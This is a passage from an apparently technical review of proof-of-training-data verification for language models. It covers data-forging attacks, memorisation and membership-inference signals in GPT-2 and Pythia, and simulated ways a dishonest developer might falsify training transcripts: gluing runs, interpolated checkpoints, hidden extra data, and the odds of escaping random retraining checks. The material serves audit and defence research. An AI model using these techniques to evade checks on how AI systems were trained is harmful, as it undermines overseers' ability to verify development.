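A fixed order also makes it hard to design examples that steer the model, because the Prover has to choose each example before it knows what the weights will be when the model trains on it. An example that pushed the model the same way from almost any weights would still work. In 2023 nobody knew how to make one, but the scheme does not rule it out.

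### Why a false run should miss the target

A Prover could still use a false dataset but otherwise follow the rules, training from the prescribed start in the hope of reaching $W^*$. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this has no realistic chance of working for neural networks, because many different sets of weights can represent the same network.

A hidden layer of a network consists of units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. If two units swap places and take their weights with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. For a layer with incoming weights $M_2$, outgoing weights $M_1$, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ and any reordering $F$ of the units,

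$$M_1 F^{T} \sigma(F M_2 x) = M_1 \sigma(M_2 x)$$

Reordering the $b$ units in a layer, along with their weights, gives $b!$ versions of the model. That is six versions for three units, and a number with more than 1,100 digits for 512 units. The versions behave identically, but their lists of weights differ, and the Verifier compares those lists.

Gradient descent treats all versions alike. If $R(W_0, \Pi)$ stands for the result of training from $W_0$ on the data sequence $\Pi$, and $P$ reorders the units, then

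$$P(R(W_0, \Pi)) = R(P(W_0), \Pi)$$

Reordering the units before training therefore gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. Common random initialisations give $W_0$ and $P(W_0)$ the same probability, so the run is equally likely to finish at any version of a given network. Suppose $K$ versions of the target all lie more than $2r$ apart. The final weights can be within $r$ of only one of them, so the chance of finishing within $r$ of the version the Prover wants is at most $1/K$. If $K$ grows faster than any polynomial in the number of weights, the Prover would need an infeasible number of seeds.

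For some models, training on a second dataset can produce the same or nearly the same weights. A linear model with enough data has a single best solution, and training reaches it from any start. A Prover could alter such a dataset slightly, train honestly from the new starting weights, and arrive at almost the same model. Choi and colleagues also describe a two-layer network whose training labels are all zero and whose weights always shrink to zero. Reordering these zero weights changes nothing, so all the reordered versions of the network are identical and $K$ is 1.

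The argument requires a trained network to have a huge number of versions that are far apart, and nobody has proved that realistic networks do. Some versions are certainly close together, since swapping two units with nearly equal weights hardly changes the list of weights. Choi and colleagues leave the necessary conditions to future work, but point out that anyone can estimate the distances for a particular model by reordering its units and measuring how far the weights move.

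The argument also covers only false data that leads to $W^*$ by chance. It holds the data sequence fixed and varies the starting weights, so it gives no guarantee against a Prover who designs the false data to lead there.

### Data forging

A Prover might keep the real checkpoints and claim that other examples produced the same updates, which is called data forging. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied it in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* because privacy laws can require a company to remove someone's data from a trained model. To avoid this work, a company could leave the model unchanged and produce a training log that omits the data.

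Forging is possible in principle because each update averages over a batch. Let $\mu$ be the average update over all possible examples and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of the update from a single one. The update $g$ from a batch of $b$ random examples then satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\lVert g - \mu \rVert_2 \ge \varepsilon\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

As $b$ grows, any two batches from the same source end up close to $\mu$, and so to each other, even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that, for any error tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that a separate dataset can forge. The result requires that the Prover can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data indefinitely. They conclude that a training log alone cannot prove that a data point was absent.

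The theorem can require enormous batches. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a batch of 10,000 examples gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing. A batch of a million has a 99 per cent chance of falling within 0.01 of the mean. To get a 99 per cent chance that every step of a 1,000-step log does so, the Prover would need about a billion examples per batch. The inequality is loose, so smaller batches might be enough, but the theorem is no evidence that a real Prover could do this.

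Thudi and colleagues also tried forging in practice, on LeNet5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. They replaced one example at a time and got errors below $10^{-4}$, or around $10^{-6}$ with large batches. Whether a Verifier would notice an error of $10^{-6}$ depends on how much honest re-runs differ, which they did not measure for comparison.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, made that comparison on four models:

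- a fully connected network for census-type tables, with 1,601 parameters
- LeNet for handwritten digits, with about 62,000
- a transformer that classifies film reviews, with about 658,000
- a cut-down version of the VGG image classifier, with 5.7 million

They logged the weights after every step, re-ran each step ten times, and took the largest discrepancy as the error to expect from an honest reproduction. Then they ran the published forging attacks on the same logs.

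| What the forger replaces | Number format | Forging error against the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | float32 or float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One example in the batch | float32 or float16 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | About the same, or up to 10 times larger |

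The formats differ in how precisely they store numbers. Float32 uses 32 bits and the other two use 16, with bfloat16 using the fewest for precision. Lower precision makes honest re-runs less exact. For LeNet with batches of 100, the honest error rose from about $10^{-8}$ in float32 to as much as $10^{-5}$ in bfloat16, which makes a forger's error harder to distinguish from an honest one. This exception matters because developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16.

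Single examples vary so much because some hardly affect the update. An example that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, and Suliman and colleagues found that the attacks could find good substitutes for such examples. The attacks found worse substitutes early in training, when losses are high. The image classifiers in the study went through the data many times, so a forger would have to replace the example at every appearance, including the early ones. A language model that trains on most texts only once has less of this protection.

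The Verifier also has to know how much error to expect from an honest Prover. For LeNet with batches of 100, re-running on the same graphics chip gave errors of about $10^{-8}$, and using a different model of chip gave $10^{-7}$. Software settings that force deterministic operations brought the error to zero on the same chip but raised it to $10^{-6}$ across chips. A Verifier who calibrated the tolerance on its own chip could therefore reject an honest Prover who used another. Loosening the tolerance a hundredfold to avoid this would shrink the Verifier's margin over the forger by the same factor. Baluta and colleagues had earlier argued that a Verifier should accept no error at all, which would defeat every existing attack. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable.

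These measurements are good evidence against the published attacks on small models, but they are not conclusive for PoTD. The transformer is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The comparison also covers single steps, whereas a PoTD Verifier may re-run a thousand steps between checkpoints. Honest noise and forging error both build up over those steps, and the gap between them could widen or narrow.

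### How rare forgeries are

Better attacks might close the gap, so it matters whether a perfect forgery exists. Suliman and colleagues prove that none exists for a fully connected classifier that trains on one example at a time, because two different examples with ordinary class labels never give the same gradient. With larger batches, infinitely many altered batches can have exactly the right gradient if the inputs have enough dimensions compared with the first hidden layer. But the altered images may contain pixel values that no real image could have. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that finding a valid forgery is computationally infeasible.

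Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how much of the space of possible data would serve as a forgery. For a target example, they define the forging set as all data points whose gradient lies within $\varepsilon$ of the target's, and bound its volume. In linear regression the gradient is the input multiplied by the model's error on it, so a forgery has to point in nearly the same direction as the original. Exact forgeries lie on curves, which have no volume. Approximate ones take up at most a share

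$$\frac{d}{d-1} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{R^2}$$

of a region of radius $R$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions and $\varepsilon/R^2 = 0.01$, that is about 1.1 per cent. For small enough tolerances the share shrinks much faster, in proportion to $\varepsilon^d$. Networks with one hidden layer of a common type (ReLU) follow the same pattern.

For smooth loss functions in general, the bound shrinks as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $r$ is the largest number of directions in which the data can change while hardly affecting the gradient. If $d - r = 20$, halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ cuts the bound by a factor of about 1,000. Dixit and colleagues must assume that $r$ is smaller than $d$, because otherwise the gradient might not change at all around a data point, and every neighbour would be a forgery.

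Larger batches weaken the result. When a forger replaces one example in a batch of $B$, that example contributes only $1/B$ of the update, and the bound grows in proportion to $B^{(d-r)/2}$. This agrees with the 2021 theorem, in which large batches made forging possible, and with the measurements on single examples.

Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would need data unusual enough for an auditor to detect with statistical tests, but their mathematics does not establish this. Because forgeries are rare, random sampling will seldom produce one, but a forger can construct one deliberately, as they acknowledge for linear regression. Natural images also fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the small volume of forgeries does not by itself mean that they look unnatural. Unless the tolerance shrinks as the number of dimensions rises, the general bound can grow without limit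 and become uninformative. The theory also assumes continuous data, whereas text consists of discrete symbols, so any collection of texts has zero volume. The paper has no experiments on language models.

For PoTD, the data-derived seed is a stronger defence than the rarity of forgeries. Thudi and colleagues placed no restriction on the order of the data and suggested that later work could add one. With this seed, replacing an example after training changes the starting weights and the entire data order, so a local forgery no longer fits. Choi and colleagues say that this rules out the forging attacks known in 2023. A Prover who planned the replacement in advance would have to choose it without knowing the weights at the step where it would appear. However, the seed does not help if the batch is so large that even a poorly matched replacement for one example stays within the retraining tolerance.

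### What remains unproved about checking in pieces

Published attacks break the original PoL scheme. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without understanding better how optimisation works in deep learning. They trace this to several open problems, which PoTD shares because it also relies on retraining pieces of a run.

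Fang and colleagues prove that every step has a smallest noise tolerance that still accepts a given share of honest updates. For a given kind of cheating, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps false acceptances below a chosen rate. If this maximum is below the minimum, no setting achieves both aims. Nobody knows how to calculate the best value, because the noise depends on the Prover's hardware and software. Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update, which also limits how far the update's direction can differ. This stopped all the attacks they tried, but they could not prove it optimal.

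Another question is which segments to check. Retraining part of a run validates the rest only if that part is sure to contain an invalid update whenever the run does. Fang and colleagues have to assume that such a subset exists and is smaller than the whole run, and they do not know how to find it. They think the PoL rule of checking the largest weight changes cannot be enough, because it treats each update in isolation. PoTD has an advantage here because the Verifier applies memorisation tests to every segment before choosing which to retrain. But those tests are also heuristics, so a segment that passes them is only probably genuine.

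It is also unknown whether someone who has the final weights can construct a valid path to them with less computation than training takes. The same training objective can produce many different models, and no one has proved that only one path leads to a particular model. Fang and colleagues did not find a practical attack based on this gap. PoTD needs a stronger guarantee than PoL here because its Prover already has one valid path to the final weights. Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation would avoid the problem if their overhead were low enough. Without such proofs, Fang and colleagues see promise in commitment mechanisms, which bind the Prover to its choices in advance. The data-derived seed binds the Prover in this way only if the model's equivalent versions lie far apart.

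## How strong the signal is in trained language models

How well the Verifier can tell a true report from a false one depends on how much a model retains of its recent training data. Theory does not give this amount, so researchers have to measure it on models whose training data and data order they already know.

### The 2023 measurements

Choi and colleagues trained the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, with 124 million parameters, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each training step used 491,520 tokens, which are words or word fragments. The run took 18,000 steps, or about 8.8 billion tokens, just under one pass through the data. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, each segment held about 490 million tokens. At GPT-2's usual length of 1,024 tokens per example, that is 480,000 examples, so a 1 per cent sample has 4,800.

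Choi and colleagues also tested Pythia models, which they had not trained themselves. The research group EleutherAI publishes these models' checkpoints and the exact order of their training data. Choi and colleagues used the versions with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, a large text collection. From the 144 checkpoints of a run, they chose three blocks: the first 19, 19 from the middle (steps 62,000 to 80,000) and the last 19. Their plots cover all three blocks for the 70M model, the middle block for the 410M model, and the middle and late blocks for the 1B model.

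In the GPT-2 run, the average memorisation score of each segment peaked at the checkpoint right after it, as the tests require. The effect was weakest at the first checkpoint, where the first segment had only a slightly larger share of examples above the median than the other segments. At that stage the model was probably improving so fast on all text that the extra gain on its own training data hardly showed. Choi and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model for two epochs, reshuffling the data in between, and found the same diagonal pattern. The second epoch could have blurred the difference between recent and older data, because the model had already trained on every text once.

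Small samples were usually enough to show the signal. The main plots use all the data for GPT-2 and 10 per cent for Pythia, but the diagonal was still visible with 1 per cent and in some cases with 0.1 per cent, or about 480 examples per GPT-2 segment. The signal was clearer in larger models. In the 1B model, it was clear at a 0.1 per cent sampling rate, even in the last few checkpoints.

The 70M model did much worse late in training. In its last block, the deltas of trained and held-out examples overlapped closely, and with smaller samples fewer rows peaked on the diagonal. Choi and colleagues link the decline to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of a run, so that each example moves the weights less. They did not test this by varying the learning rate separately, but it fits a finding in *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) that how well a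 model memorised sequences planted in its training data depended heavily on the learning rate. A weak signal at the end of a run is a problem for auditors because the last segments lead directly to the released model.

The subtraction bound needs a stronger signal than the diagonal does. It failed on the 70M model, where it was too loose to rule out large subtractions even for honest segments. It was tight for GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models, using 1 per cent of the data. For the 1B model, Choi and colleagues also tried wider gaps between checkpoints. The bound rose with the gap but was still only about 0.05 at 5,000 steps, so a Verifier could rule out a random subtraction of much more than 5 per cent. A Pythia step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so 5,000 steps cover more than 10 billion, more than the entire GPT-2 run. The test could therefore still work when developers save checkpoints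 less often.

The bound failed for the 70M-parameter Pythia model and worked for the 124M-parameter GPT-2 model. This does not establish a size threshold between them, because the models also differed in data, batch size and training length. GPT-2 trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is about 300 per parameter for the 1B model and more than 4,000 for the 70M model. The measurements cannot show whether the smallest model failed because it is small or because it trained on so much text relative to its size that each new example had little effect on it.

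### Memory of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues provide independent evidence that models remember later data better. They applied their test for derived models, which correlates training order with likelihood relative to a reference model, to Pythia and to OLMo, another family of models with published training data. The models had up to 12 billion parameters, and their training datasets ranged from 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens.

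The tests of Pythia models against their own training order used 100,000 random sequences of 64 tokens. The p-values come from the paper, and the correlations in the last column are calculated here from those p-values and the sample size.

| Pythia model | p-value | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | $10^{-23}$ | 0.03 |
| 2.8B | $5 \times 10^{-62}$ | 0.05 |
| 6.9B | $4 \times 10^{-142}$ | 0.08 |
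| 12B | $10^{-184}$ | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.03 is almost useless for drawing conclusions about any single text. The p-values are tiny because the sample is large. Kuditipudi and colleagues report correlations between 0.001 and 0.1 across the models they tried. As in the 2023 measurements, the signal is stronger in larger models.

The p-value depended heavily on the choice of reference model. With 20 million tokens from the training data of a 6.9B Pythia model, the test without a reference gave a p-value of 0.21, which is no evidence. With a Pythia model of the same size from a separate run as the reference, it gave $8 \times 10^{-20}$. A 160M Pythia reference gave 0.001, and Meta's Llama 3 8B, similar in size but from another family, gave 0.008. The best reference is evidently one that resembles the model under test, and this favours the memorisation delta.

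A model's memory of its training order also usually survives further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested about 40 models that other people had made by fine-tuning Pythia and OLMo (training them further on a smaller dataset). The p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Three small Pythia derivatives gave no strong evidence, but further training had badly damaged them, raising their loss on the original training data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. The order was also still detectable after long further pretraining. After 70,000 more steps, about half of a full Pythia run, a test on 40,000 sequences gave a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-66}$. An OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens gave a p-value below $10^{-10}$, although this required 64 million tokens of test data.

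A Verifier who suspects a spliced transcript could therefore probably extend the long-range memory check much further back by testing more examples.

In one case that came close to a real audit, the test exposed a false statement about training data with a small fraction of the compute needed for retraining. EleutherAI's documentation described a 2.8B Pythia model as trained on the deduplicated Pile. The test gave a p-value of 0.91 against the order of that dataset and $10^{-60}$ against the order of the original Pile. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that someone probably mislabelled the model. Nobody was trying to deceive, so the case doesn't show whether the test resists cheating.

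Kuditipudi and colleagues knew the true order of each run. A PoTD Verifier has a harder task, because the reported order may be false or incomplete. If a developer had skipped a random half of the listed data, the correlation for a 6.9B model would fall from 0.08 to roughly 0.04, but the p-value for 100,000 sequences would still be around $10^{-36}$. The test would confirm a connection with the reported run without revealing that half the listed data was skipped.

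### How well single texts can be identified

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually with access only to the finished model. Researchers developed it to study privacy, and copyright holders would like to use it as evidence. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen text from the training data above a randomly chosen text from outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

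*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled test. The researchers compared the loss on a text in the target model with the losses in many reference models, some trained with the text and some without it. This method takes a lot of computation, and they trained more than 4,000 reference models in all, with 128 for each attack. The models followed the GPT-2 design and had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Each was trained for one epoch on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of computing power.

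Even this method never reached an AUC of 0.7 under those conditions, and its AUC did not rise steadily with model size. The highest was 0.699, for a model with 85M parameters, followed by 0.689 at 302M, 0.547 at 489M and 0.553 at 1B. Repeated training made texts easier to identify. A 44M model had an AUC of 0.620 when trained for one pass through its data, and 0.744 when trained instead for two passes through half of the data.

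Hayes and colleagues also followed individual texts in a model with 140 million parameters. Texts from the end of the training run were generally easier to identify than earlier ones, in line with the results on training order. But many of the predictions for single texts would have flipped with a different random seed.

These figures look discouraging beside the tight subtraction bounds that Choi and colleagues reported, so it helps to put both on one scale. Suppose that the scores of trained and held-out texts follow bell curves of equal width whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

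$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The same $d$ determines what the memorisation tests would find in an honest segment. Real scores need not follow bell curves, so the table is only a rough guide.

| Starting figure | $d$ | AUC | Subtraction bound at $p = 0.1$ | Trained texts above the held-out median |
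|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues, 1B model | 0.19 | 0.553 | 0.71 | 57% |
| Hayes and colleagues, 85M model | 0.74 | 0.699 | 0.22 | 77% |
| Bound of 0.05, as Choi and colleagues found at 1B | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 90% |

If a Verifier's signal were as weak as the one in the first row, the subtraction bound would be useless. Larger samples would not help, because they make the estimate of 0.71 more precise without lowering it. The data-order test would still work, because about 575 of 1,000 examples would exceed the median, and a false order would produce that many only about once in a million tries.

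The most likely reason for the gap between the first and last rows is that the Verifier tests each text soon after the model trained on it and can compare the model with the preceding checkpoint, whereas Hayes and colleagues tested finished models on data from the whole run. This is an inference, since nobody in these studies applied both methods to the same model.

Results on fine-tuned models suggest that comparing a model with an earlier version of itself identifies training texts better than using its loss alone. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to identify the texts used for fine-tuning, with the model from before fine-tuning as the reference, which is much like comparing two checkpoints. On seven transformers, the standard type of language model, the loss alone gave an average AUC of 0.622. Adjusting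 it by the earlier model's loss raised this to 0.760. A small neural network that compared the two models' predictions token by token reached 0.908, and its most useful inputs were those that related one model to the other.

Ilić and colleagues trained this network only on transformers, yet it did even better on three models with other designs, with AUCs from 0.936 to 0.972. The trace is probably a general result of training to predict the next token. The gap between 0.760 and 0.908 suggests that the memorisation delta, which uses one average loss per text, leaves much of the available information unused. But these AUCs do not carry over directly to PoTD, because a fine-tuning dataset is far smaller than a pretraining segment and a model may memorise more of each text in it.

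### Whether the false-positive problem applies to PoTD

Some researchers reject membership inference as proof of training, however high its AUC. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider an author who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on her book. She can show that the model predicts her text unusually well, but she must also show that a model trained without the book would rarely do so. To measure this false-positive rate, she would have to train such models, and she has neither the company's full dataset nor the money.

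The usual substitute is to run the test on texts that the model cannot have trained on, such as articles published after its training ended. But these cover different topics and events from older articles, so the model may predict them less well even if it trained on neither. Another suggestion is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the training data. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had not trained on any of the novels' text would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him.

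They also prove when such a test is sound. Let the author draw a text $x$ uniformly at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$, and suppose that the choice has no influence on the training of a model that did not use $x$. She then ranks all the texts in $\mathcal{X}$ by the model's loss. The probability that $x$ lands among the best $k$ by chance satisfies

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

A random string hidden in a web page can meet these conditions. A test that requires the string to rank first among 1,000 equally likely strings has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 per cent and does not involve training another model.

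PoTD comes much closer to these conditions than a lawsuit does. The seed randomly divides the reported dataset into segments and a held-out set, so the segments do not differ systematically from the held-out set in date or topic. If the Prover actually trained on unrelated data, the training favours neither the examples reported for segment 7 nor the held-out examples. A reported example ranked with 99 held-out examples then has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. This is an inference from the lemma, which Zhang and colleagues prove for data owners, not for auditors with checkpoints.

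The guarantee weakens when the Prover plans the lie in advance. The lemma requires the random draw to be independent of the training, but a Prover who knows the data order could make the hidden training depend on which texts the Verifier will expect in each segment.

Unlike the author in the lawsuit, a Verifier with checkpoints can find out how the model would have treated certain texts if it had not trained on them. The Verifier can start from the checkpoint before the segment and retrain that segment without those texts. This takes as much compute as retraining any other segment, but it does not require training a whole new model.

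In court, a false positive means wrongly finding that the company used the book. In PoTD, the Prover claims to have used the data, so a false positive lets a false report pass. The lemma limits only false positives, so an honest Prover whose model memorises too little can still fail the test.

### Altered copies of the reported data

The Verifier can tell from the comparison with held-out texts that the model trained on something like the reported data, but may not be able to tell whether the texts were exactly the same. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much altered copies of a text add to a model's memory of the original. They added artificial 100-token sequences, along with altered copies of each, to the data used to further train four existing models. Then they worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect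 on membership inference as the altered ones. A value of 0.5 means that an altered copy contributes half as much as an exact one.

| Altered copy | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |

The first two rows show the range across the four models, which had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The paraphrase results are from one of these models, GPT-Neo 1.3B.

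Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. Of the three sets of paraphrases, GPT-4o's kept the most original wording and had the highest value. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random had a value of 0.43, higher than any paraphrase, even though the replacements badly distort its meaning. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised the value only from 0.54 to 0.65.

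For PoTD, this suggests that the memorisation tests would usually detect training on a loose paraphrase of the reported data, but could miss light editing. Suppose, roughly, that the separation between trained and held-out texts shrinks in proportion to these values. If exact training gives a subtraction bound of 0.05, copies with a tenth of their tokens changed would give about 0.2, even though the model had trained on none of the reported texts as written. The paraphrases would give between 0.4 and 0.7, high enough to trigger retraining of the segment. Retraining could expose the edited copies because it compares weights, but only if the edits change the updates by more than hardware noise does. Light edits can be important, because a few words can reverse an instruction or change the answer to a question.

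The illustration goes further than the evidence supports, because the models in these experiments trained on several versions of each sequence, including the original. A PoTD example may appear only once. Shilov and colleagues found in 2024 that membership inference on planted sequences reached an AUC of only 0.59 after one appearance, compared with 0.90 after ten exact copies. Nobody in these studies measured the delta of an original text after training a model only on an edited version. The 2026 paper also leaves open whether larger models, or models trained from scratch, respond more to meaning.

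Near-duplicates also occur in honest datasets. In the Pile, almost 30 per cent of the duplicated sequences that the 2024 study collected had at least one near-copy differing by no more than four tokens. Removing duplicate documents leaves many near-duplicates in place. In SlimPajama, which had already been deduplicated this way, sequences with 1,000 exact copies had on average about 4,000 further close variants. Many came from templates, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes, which differ little except in the name and a few facts.

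Random shuffling spreads such variants across segments and the held-out set, so they should not make a false order look true, but they can still weaken the tests. If a held-out article about one commune closely resembles articles in segment 7, training on that segment also lowers the loss on the held-out article. The held-out deltas then move towards those of the trained examples, which loosens the bound for an honest Prover.

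### The distance to current models

Choi and colleagues measured the deltas in models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the evidence on training order covers models with up to 12 billion. In 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Leading developers generally do not publish the sizes of their newest models.

The evidence that the signal is stronger in larger models comes mainly from Pythia, where every size trained on about the same amount of text. Hayes and colleagues also found that membership inference improved with model size when they kept the dataset fixed at about 8 million examples, but the trend disappeared when they increased the data in proportion to the parameters. Developers of large models increase both data and parameters, so a larger model may retain less than the Pythia results suggest.

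The total amount of data may matter less for PoTD than for membership inference, because the Verifier tests only the latest segment. Segment length, learning rate and batch size would then matter more. Small modern models could be the harder case. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. That ratio is closer to that of the 70M Pythia model, where the bound failed, than to that of the 1B model, where it worked.

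The published studies do not measure the strength of the signal in a model of the largest current size. A developer could settle much of this question without an outside auditor, because the measurement needs only saved checkpoints, a record of the data order and the losses on a small sample from each segment.

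## Attacks simulated by the tests' authors

The measurements on GPT-2 and Pythia come from honest training runs. Choi and colleagues also falsified transcripts and examined them as a Verifier would, to see how the checks perform on dishonest ones. Most of these experiments use their 18-segment GPT-2 run.

### Gluing two runs together

Choi and colleagues simulated gluing by joining two GPT-2 runs, switching from the first to the second after the 9th checkpoint. They assumed the Prover had followed the prescribed data order before and after the switch, so the order would not arouse suspicion.

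The join was obvious in the weight-change plot. Separate runs usually end up far apart, so the step across the join was much longer than the steps around it. Jia and colleagues had already pointed out this weakness of gluing in 2021.

Choi and colleagues also used the long-range memory check to detect the join. The model's memory of the older segments stopped abruptly at the join on the heatmap.

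This heatmap uses all the training data, for clarity, so the experiment doesn't show how small a sample would be enough. Older segments leave fainter traces than the newest one, so a Verifier would probably need more examples to see them than to see the diagonal. The experiment also covers only one pair of runs. Two runs that shared much of their early training would lie closer together and have memorised some of the same data, which would weaken both signs.

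### Invented checkpoints

To avoid the long step, a Prover can interpolate between two real checkpoints, $W_A$ and $W_B$:

$$W_a = a\,W_B + (1-a)\,W_A, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

With twelve evenly spaced averages, each reported step covers only a thirteenth of the distance.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, using real checkpoints up to the 5th and then averages of the 5th and a final checkpoint. They repeated it on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, replacing everything between the 67th and 80th checkpoints. In both cases they chose the values of $a$ so that the held-out loss followed a normal curve. The falsified and honest curves coincided, so the validation-loss check could not detect the falsification. This is the only attack they simulated that was designed to pass a particular check.

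The memorisation test detected the attack. With 1 per cent of the data, the heatmap had no diagonal for the invented checkpoints in either model, because training on the reported data had not produced them.

The weight-change plot might also help detect this attack, for a different reason. Training follows a winding path, so a straight line between two points on that path is shorter. If thirteen successive weight changes had equal lengths and were all at right angles to each other, the endpoints would be only $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ lengths apart, and each of thirteen equal steps along the straight line would be 0.28 times the normal length. The real figure would depend on how much the path bends. The protocol flags any weight change unlike its neighbours, so it should also flag steps that are too short, but Choi and colleagues show no weight-change plot for this attack.

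In the preprint, they note that the Prover could respond by giving each invented checkpoint some real training on the data reported for it, which could restore the diagonal. They expect the extra training to add a large weight change that a Verifier might notice, but they did not test this, and the NeurIPS version omits the point. The experiments therefore show that the Verifier can detect plain averages, but not that it can detect invented checkpoints in general.

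### Unreported data

To simulate data addition, Choi and colleagues altered one segment of the GPT-2 run at a time: the 1st, 10th or 18th. In one version they added 50 per cent more web text from the same collection, about 245 million tokens. In another they added 5 per cent more data in the form of GitHub code, about 25 million tokens, to represent a kind of data the Prover has not reported. They ran each version, and an honest one, with four random seeds.

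The memorisation test, again with a 1 per cent sample, showed no difference between the honest and dishonest runs, even when the dishonest run used 50 per cent more data. The model had trained on every reported example, so those examples had normal scores, and the Verifier cannot score a text it does not have. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, raise the same objection to relying on signs of overfitting, because a correct pattern on the reported data does not rule out training on other data.

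The weight-change plot showed a spike at the altered segment. Extra training steps move the weights further. Training for 50 per cent more steps would lengthen a segment's weight change by 50 per cent if every step pointed in the same direction, or by about 22 per cent if the directions were unrelated, because $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$. By the same reasoning, 5 per cent more steps should add only 2.5 to 5 per cent. The small addition of code also produced a visible spike, so unfamiliar data probably moves the weights further per example than more of the same data does.

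Choi and colleagues then retrained the altered segments on the reported data alone and measured how far the results were from the reported checkpoints. For comparison, they measured how far apart repeated honest runs ended. Retraining distinguished both kinds of addition from honest variation. However, they ran all their experiments on four Nvidia A40 graphics chips, so this comparison probably contains no noise from differences between chip models. Suliman and colleagues found larger errors across different chips in their own experiments. A Verifier with other hardware would need a looser tolerance and might miss additions that Choi and colleagues could detect.

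In another experiment in the preprint, Choi and colleagues added much less data of the same kind, $\tfrac{1}{32}$ of a segment (about 3 per cent, or 66 million tokens). They added it to the 1st, 72nd or 143rd segment of the 70-million-parameter Pythia run, with five random seeds. Retraining again revealed the addition. They report a suspicious spike in the weight-change plot only for the 72nd segment, midway through training, so a Verifier who relied on the plot might not have retrained the other two.

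The learning rate may explain this. Developers usually raise it at the start of a run and lower it later, so weight changes vary in honest runs too. In the GPT-2 run, the learning rate rose steadily over the first two segments and then fell to a tenth of its peak by the end. It averaged about a quarter of the peak in segment 1 and three quarters in segment 2, so comparing these two segments is little help in detecting hidden data.

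The NeurIPS version omits the small Pythia addition and is more cautious about the plot. Choi and colleagues explain there that the Verifier must first estimate how far an honest segment would have moved the weights, which may require retraining several segments and interpolating between the results. In the simulations, the honest runs provided this distance directly, but an auditor has only the Prover's transcript.

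### The odds of random retraining

If a Prover adds data to so many segments that none stands out, the Verifier depends on the segments picked at random. When $k$ of $m$ segments contain unreported data and the Verifier retrains $q$ of them, the chance of picking only honest ones is

$$\Pr[\text{escape}] = \frac{\binom{m-k}{q}}{\binom{m}{q}}$$

If the Prover altered nine of the 18 segments, the chance that three segments picked at random are all honest is 9/18 × 8/17 × 7/16, or about 10 per cent. If the Prover altered only one segment, the chance of missing it is 15/18, or about 83 per cent.

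| Segments altered, out of 18 | Chance of escape if the Verifier retrains 3 | Chance of escape if the Verifier retrains 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 67% |
| 3 | 56% | 27% |
| 6 | 27% | 5% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.5% |

Retraining three of the 18 segments takes a sixth of the computing used for the original run, and retraining six takes a third. To have at least a 90 per cent chance of finding a single altered segment, the Verifier would have to retrain 17, which takes almost as much computing as repeating the whole run.

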